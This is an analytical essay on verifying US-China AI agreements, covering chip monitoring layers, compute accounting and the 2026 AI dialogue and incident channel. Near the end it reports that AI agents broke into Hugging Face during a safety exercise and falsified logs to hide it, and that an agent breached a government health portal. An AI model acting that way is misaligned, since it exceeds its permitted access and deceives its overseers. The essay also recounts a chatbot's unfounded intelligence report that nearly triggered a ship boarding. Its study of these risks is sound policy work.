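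The history of rockets shows that military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to tell apart. In 1964 a proposed freeze on long-range missiles failed partly because the Soviet Union launched missiles and spacecraft with the same boosters from the same sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos and looked different from space rockets, so the two governments could verify limits on them using satellites alone.

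The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit weapons that destroy satellites, and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The United States would have needed to inspect Soviet spacecraft, but it did not want Soviet inspectors examining its own.

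Vaynman and Volpe put AI firmly in the dead zone. The same model can plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army, and an inspector could tell which only by examining its code, data and use. They therefore reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI". Countries let the IAEA into their nuclear power stations because the visits revealed little about their armed forces, but AI inspections would reveal much more.

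Vaynman and Volpe's alternative is a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by requiring it to run on distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from profitable markets. The distinction could make an agreement about weapons easier to check, but it would help less with transformative AI, where a civilian system might give its owner the lead. Vaynman and Volpe assume that the major powers will reach each milestone at nearly the same time, so their proposal is not designed for a world in which one of them pulls far ahead.

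### Counting chips

Other researchers are more hopeful because they would inspect hardware rather than software. The largest AI systems need thousands of specialized chips, which inspectors can count. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a ban on producing nuclear bomb material is easier to check than a ban on making it into bombs, because producing the material requires a few large plants, while making the bombs is a smaller operation that could take place at many military bases.

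Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that chips are in one way easier to control than nuclear technology. Each dual-use good that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies. If the trends of 2024 continued, the largest training run in 2030 would need about 5 gigawatts, enough for a city of a million people. Baker (2023) concludes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* that, with certain preparations, verifying AI agreements would be no harder than the nuclear verification states have already managed.

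Belfield proposes letting countries import the best chips only if they accept international oversight of AI. This might persuade Brazil, but it would be a weak incentive for China, which already can't buy Nvidia's best chips and is trying to make its own.

Counting chips doesn't show what they are doing. According to Daley, a monitor who wanted to know whether a training run had stayed below a limit might ask how many chips there were, how they were connected, how busy they were and what they were running. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country could mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks were and which sites did secret work. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that new technology can improve monitoring and spying at once. AI makes the problem worse because a rival could store the data it collected and analyse it years later with much better systems.

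Daley thinks these difficulties make one another worse. A state that fears spying restricts access, which makes its rival less certain that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use this uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying.

The nuclear test ban talks of 1963 show how politics can shape demands for inspection. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from seismology. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

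### Six ways to check a data centre

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research and interviews with 18 experts to describe how two hostile governments could check each other's use of thousands of AI chips over several months. A monitor would have to establish that each declared use of the chips was what their owner claimed and met the agreed rules, and that there were no undeclared uses. The paper proposes six largely independent ways to do this, called layers.

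| Layer | What it observes | What the rival might learn | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Records of what each chip has run | Models, data and code, if the protection failed | Some features are already common, but serious security problems remain |
| Devices on the network | Data passing between chips | Models, data and code, if the protection failed | Some versions could fit existing chips, but the methods need research |
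| Sensors in the data centre | Physical signs of activity, such as power use | When and how heavily a site works | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Whatever employees choose to pass on | Nearly ready |
| Interviews with staff | Employees' answers | Secrets that slip out in an answer | Simple, with precedents |
| National intelligence | What spies, satellites and intercepts pick up | Anything they find | Already in use |

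Several layers of monitoring together could deter cheating that one alone would not. If three layers each had a 0.2 chance of catching a violation in a quarter, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one would catch it over two quarters would be 0.74, above the threshold of 0.67. Six such layers would reach 0.74 in a single quarter. But a government that is good at keeping secrets from one kind of monitor is probably good at keeping them from others, so the real figures would be lower.

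The verification layers that rely on people need no new technology, but they are unpredictable. Outsiders learned much of what they did about Iraq's hidden biological programme only because Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. Baker and colleagues say the value of whistleblowers depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

The technical layers are an attempt to escape Coe and Vaynman's trade-off by telling the inspector whether a state has complied and nothing else. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, explain how this could work:

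1. While a data centre runs a program, trusted hardware produces a short code from the program and its data. The code doesn't reveal them, but it will later show whether anyone has substituted something else.
2. The state sends the real program and data to a neutral data centre, which both governments have helped to build and secure.
3. The neutral centre checks them against the code and runs tests that the two sides agreed on.
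4. The inspecting government receives only the result.

Both governments would need to inspect the hardware first and monitor it afterwards. Each would also have to believe that the neutral centre didn't leak information, so this scheme replaces some of the trust in the rival with trust in the centre and its engineers.

A simpler method is to account for the chips' time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a register of everything a data centre's chips have done. A monitor could check parts of it by running the work again. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If monitors can confirm 6.5 million of them, 0.7 million remain unexplained. At that monthly rate, a forbidden run that needed 20 million chip-hours would take more than two years. The same inspection gives less assurance as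 the technology improves, because if better methods halved the computing needed, the run would take about 14 months.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, the chips in a group of 128 could exchange data freely with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The group could still be used to answer users' questions but would be of little use in a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables and equipment but not the code, so the owner would reveal much less.

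Even perfect measurement of computing power would not fully measure the danger from AI. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors might show that a training run stayed below a limit without showing that the limit made anyone safer. Daley notes that newer systems can also gain abilities without a new training run, by doing more computation when they answer a question.

### How long it would take

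According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. They estimate that in less than two years, engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip and check its work. They think engineers could then fit it to existing chips. Most of the other methods they examine need years of research first.

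Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chip after as little as several months of focused work. New features inside chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and then replace a large share of those in use. Buyers would also struggle to prove that a rival's chip had no hidden functions.

They think states can already verify some agreements, such as one to pool resources for a shared project. In their view, states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Rules about weapons that use AI are the hardest to verify, and five years would bring only limited progress. The promise to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, which Scott Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, belongs to this hardest group.

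These estimates differ partly because building a device is much quicker than showing that it can withstand a hostile government. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been tested under pressure. The three reports agree that verification is feasible, but their agreement counts for less than agreement among three separate teams would, because Miles Brundage co-wrote both Baker's and Harack's reports and Aaron Scher contributed to Harack's as well as his own.

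Money is unlikely to be the main difficulty with inspections. Coe and Vaynman treat their budget as negligible compared with the costs of arming and war, and Belfield expects the largest AI projects to need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Harack and colleagues expect governments to argue about lost secrecy, delay and slower computing as well as money.

Five years of work begun in 2025 would finish in 2030, but Brundage expects that by 2027 AI will be capable of most economically valuable computer work. If he is right, an early agreement would have to rely on inspectors, cameras, informants and spies while engineers developed the remaining monitoring tools.

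Daley, writing in August 2026, describes recent work in which engineers measured and reduced the information that technical methods leak to the inspector in six narrowly defined tasks. He doubts that this shows what would happen across a whole agreement, with a government trying to learn as much as it could. He wants laboratories and agencies to test such systems in short cycles before negotiators commit themselves. As a precedent, he cites an international group of scientists who spent two decades testing methods for detecting nuclear explosions before governments agreed to a comprehensive ban.

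### After the inspectors leave

Harack and colleagues leave out agreements that concern only beliefs or intentions, because inspectors would have nothing to observe. Years of clean inspections are also weaker evidence of a government's intentions than they seem. Suppose that under strict monitoring a security-seeking state complies in 99% of years, and an expansionist state complies in 95% because it fears detection. An observer who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the state was security-seeking would raise that estimate to only 60% after ten years of compliance. The better the monitoring deters cheating, the less an observer can learn from a good record about how the state would act without it.

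When a state leaves an agreement and expels the inspectors, the expulsion is the last useful warning its rival gets. A state that expected a decisive lead might never accept inspectors at all. Daley argues that warning mainly helps the side that is behind, and that a leading state expecting a lasting advantage has no reason to provide it.

Under one proposal, inspectors would check for restraints built into the AI itself. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing systems that refuse to help violate international agreements, much as Delaney suggests designing them to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. Scher and Thiergart think this is probably feasible for the systems of 2024 after a few years of research, but perhaps extremely difficult for much more capable ones. Inspectors could check for such restraints only while they had access to the system.

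Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, raises the possibility of deliberately leaving American AI infrastructure open to attack, so that China could punish the United States for misusing its lead. He adds that this reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage. If the United States gained a decisive strategic advantage, China could not do that much damage, even if its inspectors were still inside the data centres.

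## What governments say and do about each other's AI

No inspectors check Chinese or American data centres, so each government has to judge the other's aims from its statements and conduct. The statements are weak evidence. Trump and Xi have both said that people must stay in control of AI, but a leader who intended otherwise would say the same. Trump's talk of dominance should also be discounted somewhat, because he is often addressing American voters.

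Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of a government's intentions than statements are. Telling a rival about an embarrassing accident or halting a leading AI project might count. But a sacrifice alone doesn't show that a government can be trusted, since it might give up billions of dollars in exports because it fears its rival or wants to dominate it.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

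According to a history by Fudan University in Shanghai, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start official talks on AI. Delegations met in Geneva the following May. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. No second round followed while Biden was in office.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement required little of either government, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine decide. It was still a small shift by China, because the United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment, and an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it that May. Neither side can check whether the other is keeping its commitment.

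After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two countries' leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced the dialogue when Geopolitechs published *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, though Trump and Scott Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) mentions that both governments worry that terrorists and criminal gangs will misuse AI. Cooperating against such groups takes comparatively little trust, because each government benefits whatever the other intends.

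The first session took place in September as part of the eighth round of trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. During Xi's visit to Washington a few days later, the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and an incident channel. Because the AI talks are part of the trade negotiations, senior officials lead them, but trade disputes could disrupt them. The current trade truce lasts only until January.

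On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that both governments had confirmed 27 November for the next session. Public reports leave it unclear whether the session took place or what it produced. The leaders had discussed AI in Shenzhen eight days before the scheduled date, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had interpreted the promise of an exchange by November as a reference to that meeting.

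The two governments have described the Shenzhen discussion differently. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed, more specifically, that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The 2024 statement covered only nuclear weapons, but it is firmer because both governments published it.

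### Two versions of one agreement

The White House and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs each published a list of what Trump and Xi agreed to in September. The Korea Times quotes the American wording on AI, and the Chinese wording is in the ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
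| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
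| Choice of term | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. In a statement quoted by Mint, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", and it kept using the term "artificial intelligence". The difference in wording could matter in a crisis, because a government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident could say that the accident didn't involve superintelligence in the researchers' stricter sense.

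Otherwise the two versions of the AI agreement are nearly identical, which was easy because neither requires much of anyone. The same lists differ more on Iran. The White House said Iran could never have a nuclear weapon, while the Chinese ministry said Iran should honour its commitment not to develop one.

The two governments also want different things from the dialogue. Guo said China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. A UN system would limit the country in the lead more than the one behind, so each position fits its country's interests and reveals little about how either country would use an advantage.

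### Dominance and chips

The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Much of the plan concerns energy, regulation and selling American systems to allies, so "dominance" could mean little more than a large share of the market. Chinese officials cannot know whether a later president would settle for that.

Weeks before the September summit, Trump asked American companies not to slow down, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. He also said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. After meeting Xi, he told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because America was far ahead, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported. A country that is behind would like its rival to pause whether or not it wants peace, so a Chinese proposal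 for a pause is weak evidence of good intentions. An American offer to pause would be stronger evidence, because the United States would be giving up a lead.

The United States has tried to stay ahead mainly through export controls. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in September 2022 that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies, and the following month the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Trump has since allowed some sales, but on 16 November 2026 his administration moved to stop Chinese companies from renting such chips in other countries. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the new rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, therefore also runs a department that helped write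 the latest restrictions on China's AI industry.

The United States would want to keep these chips from China whether it feared a Chinese attack or planned to coerce China. If it would impose controls with probability 0.8 out of fear and 0.9 in order to coerce, the controls should lower China's trust (the probability it assigns to the fearful motive) only from 0.5 to 0.47. The controls can still badly harm relations, because they slow China's AI development whatever the motive.

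China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China could retaliate by restricting the minerals that American manufacturers need. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks China should also hold off on reimposing its controls on rare earths. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, she calls Trump "Xi's best option" for stopping the spiral of export controls. On that view, Xi was warm towards Trump in Shenzhen because he lacked better options, so his warmth shows little about trust.

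Trump has held back some tougher limits on chips, telling reporters that he did not want to insult China just before his trip. He also suggested letting China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. Neither concession would be much of a signal, because the first was a delay and the second would give China the chips only after they had lost much of their military and commercial value.

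### Commercial AI in American operations

In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces had used Anthropic's model Claude in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro. At the time, the Pentagon was demanding that AI companies permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. At the end of the month Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. American forces reportedly still used Claude in the attack on Iran that began the next day. Anthropic sued the government, while OpenAI, a competitor, agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

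The use of Claude in these operations is weak evidence that AI made the United States more aggressive, since Trump would probably have ordered both attacks without it. The government's dispute with Anthropic matters more for trust in American restraint. Delaney suggested that American AI systems could reassure China if companies built them to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. But when Anthropic kept two restrictions on the use of its model, the American government punished the company. Beijing would have to expect a future administration to respond the same way to a rule that protected China.

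China's defence ministry condemned the Pentagon's demand and the use of AI against other countries, but the Chinese government still agreed to the dialogue two months later. Iran reacted with force in March, when its drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. An Iranian news agency linked the attack in Bahrain to the centre's support for American military and intelligence work. The attacks show that having civilian customers does not necessarily protect a data centre. Iran was already at war and firing at many other targets in the Gulf, though, so a country at peace might not do the same.

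A mistake by an AI chatbot nearly caused a clash between the United States and China. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, relays a CNN report about an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command. During the war with Iran, the analyst used the chatbot to examine information about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. It produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found that the evidence did not support it. CNN had four sources for the story. The Pentagon declined to comment, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

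Huxiu's article notes that the New York talks began two days after CNN published its report, and suggests that the mistake led to the incident channel. Neither government has said so. The leaders had already agreed in May to hold a dialogue, but the plan for a channel came later and may have been partly a response to this case.

The near-boarding also exposes a weakness in the understanding that Bessent described. One analyst asked the chatbot for a report, officers believed it, and commanders sent the aircraft, so the operation would have met the requirement for human involvement even if American troops had boarded the ship. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

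### What Washington objects to

American officials object to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which companies and universities share technology with the armed forces. China's 2017 national AI plan called for civilian and military users to share AI with each other, and a law passed the same year requires organizations and citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. The Pentagon also buys AI from private companies, and its treatment of Anthropic makes the difference between the two countries smaller than American officials suggest. But Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon in public and take the government to court, which would be far more dangerous for a Chinese company.

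Cyber operations are probably the most serious evidence about China's restraint. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had broken into American energy, water, transport and communications networks, apparently to prepare for sabotage in a crisis. The Wall Street Journal later reported that a Chinese official had indirectly admitted the attacks at a meeting in Geneva, and that the Americans present took his remarks as a warning about Taiwan. China publicly denies involvement. If the American account is right, China has prepared to harm American civilians, though it might see this as a way to deter American intervention. The United States presumably prepares for similar operations in China.

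Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations. In September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "distillation", or training a model on the outputs of a better one. Huxiu notes that China answered the accusation and still took part in the talks that month. Trump was also under pressure to confront Xi over reports that Beijing had given Tehran intelligence for attacks on American troops, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

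Several leading Chinese companies let anyone download their models, which the main American laboratories seldom do with their best ones. But foreigners know much less about how the Chinese armed forces use AI. Liao says the People's Liberation Army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents do. Such speed would worry an American commander whatever China's political aims, because it leaves less time to correct a mistake.

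### What analysts write about the rival's motives

Chinese officials do cite America's wars. In February 2023 the foreign ministry published *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, which repeats Kushi and Toft's figure of nearly 400 American military interventions since 1776. That figure includes threats and displays of force, which the paper does not mention. Its chapter on technology covers American measures against Huawei and China's chip industry. The paper treats the wars and the chip controls as parts of a single effort to dominate other countries.

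Chinese commentary on the AI talks seems to draw more on technology policy than on wars. An analyst named Chen, quoted in translation by Asia Times, says the United States "only wants to walk away with maximum political gain at minimum cost". He argues that it won't compromise on export controls and wants global AI rules that keep other nations permanently behind. He predicted that US containment of China would become more obvious after the November midterm elections.

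The rule of 16 November came within two weeks of the vote, which is consistent with Chen's prediction. But the timing alone doesn't show that the administration waited for the elections, since it may have had other reasons to tighten controls then.

American intelligence agencies said in their 2025 threat assessment that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. Washington wants that position for itself, and the strategy does not show what China would do after achieving it. American critics of China tend to cite promises they believe it broke, on commercial hacking, Hong Kong and the South China Sea. In September 2015 Xi said China did not intend to militarize the Spratly Islands, and within three years it had reportedly placed missiles there.

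China's complaint about wars is mostly about whether the United States will restrain itself, while the American complaint about broken promises is mostly about whether China will comply with an agreement. If these are the real worries, better inspections would reassure Washington more than Beijing. China would want limits on how far ahead the United States could get, which Trump has refused.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in America's AI lead gives him more room to approve the talks. At a Council on Foreign Relations panel reported by VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. McGuire thinks September's modest results may be nearly as much as the relationship can support.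 Both could be right if the United States feels secure enough to hold talks but not to make concessions.

### Unofficial talks and other countries

Scientists and former officials began discussing these problems before their governments did. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy started a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. In 2020 two of its leaders, the retired American general John Allen and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, proposed that the United States and China keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons resembles their proposal, though it is hard to show that the dialogue caused it.

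Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together leading computer scientists from China and Western countries. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines", including one against AI systems copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval. Participants in such meetings can speak more freely than diplomats because their statements don't commit their governments. For the same reason, a Chinese professor's signature is only weak evidence of Xi's intentions, although the Chinese government could have stopped the professor from attending.

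玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says in its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that it talked to participants in unofficial dialogues and to Jerry McNerney, a California state senator. McNerney suggested that if the federal government moved slowly, California could build trust and a framework of rules with China first. A state government has no authority over American forces or export controls, so such an effort could help with safety standards but not with the fears behind the AI race.

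Other governments have shown little desire to let the United States or China decide for them. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in January 2026 that his country was working with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers" (the largest cloud computing companies). A month later, the UN General Assembly approved the members of a new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against it. Voting for the panel required no sacrifice, and many of the countries that did so still buy American chips and Chinese equipment. China presents itself as their ally on this question, but it has also proposed a world AI organization headquartered in Shanghai.

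American control over advanced AI chips already affects companies in other countries. HeadTopics reports that companies based in the United States are exempt from the new US licence requirement for shipping these chips to Brazil and four Asian countries. An American cloud company can therefore build a data centre in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian one can.

### What the incident channel could reveal

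So far the incident channel has required almost nothing of either government. Berkowitz reports that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) breaking into computers in the other country. Chan suggested an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

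Accidents like these have already happened between friendly countries and companies. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. OpenAI said it discovered that its agents were responsible for the July attack only about a week after it began. A government can't warn a rival about an accident it doesn't know about, and Triolo says both countries would first have to require their main AI companies to report serious incidents to their governments.

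Even a prompt call might not persuade the other side. In the Straits Times article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would show that an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. Suppose China finds an American AI agent in its power grid and thinks an accident is as likely as an attack. The following probabilities are invented.

| What the United States does | Chance if it was an accident | Chance if it was an attack | China's belief that it was an accident |
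|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Calls, but offers no evidence | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Calls, and hands over the agent's logs and a way to stop it | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.92 |

If the United States calls without evidence, China will be more suspicious than before, because a government that had really had an accident would usually have something to show. Handing over the logs would be convincing but risky for the United States, because China might learn from them how the best American agents work and which weaknesses they found in Chinese networks. China would take a similar risk by explaining how the agent had damaged its grid. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how the two governments protect such information.

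The channel would be most persuasive if one government used it to report a serious accident that the other had not noticed. That government would be admitting a failure, and perhaps revealing how capable its systems were, when it could have kept quiet. Several such reports would be good evidence that it would be honest about breaches of a later agreement, but much weaker evidence of restraint, because an expansionist government might also want to prevent an accidental war. If neither side used the channel, it would be hard to tell whether there had been no incidents or both sides had hidden them.

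玉渊谭天 wants the two governments to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to report one. Such rules would turn the channel into a small agreement that each side could keep or break. Washington and Moscow made one in 1971, when each promised to notify the other at once of an accidental or unauthorized incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. But an explosion is much easier to recognize than a misbehaving AI agent. Huxiu says the two sides still disagree about who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security, and that China does not want the United States to decide alone.

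The two governments also need people to run the channel. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither government has an institution that can test AI models and also has authority over national security. Bessent and He can agree on a channel, but they can't examine an AI agent's logs. The armed forces have separate arrangements. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington in early November, and officers met in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit to discuss safety at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The trade officials, the military or both might have to deal with an AI agent in a power grid.

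*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the American and Chinese governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. Experience with other channels supports this. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI agent could do a great deal of damage while a minister decided whether to answer, so technical staff on each side would need permission to exchange information and shut the agent down without waiting for him.
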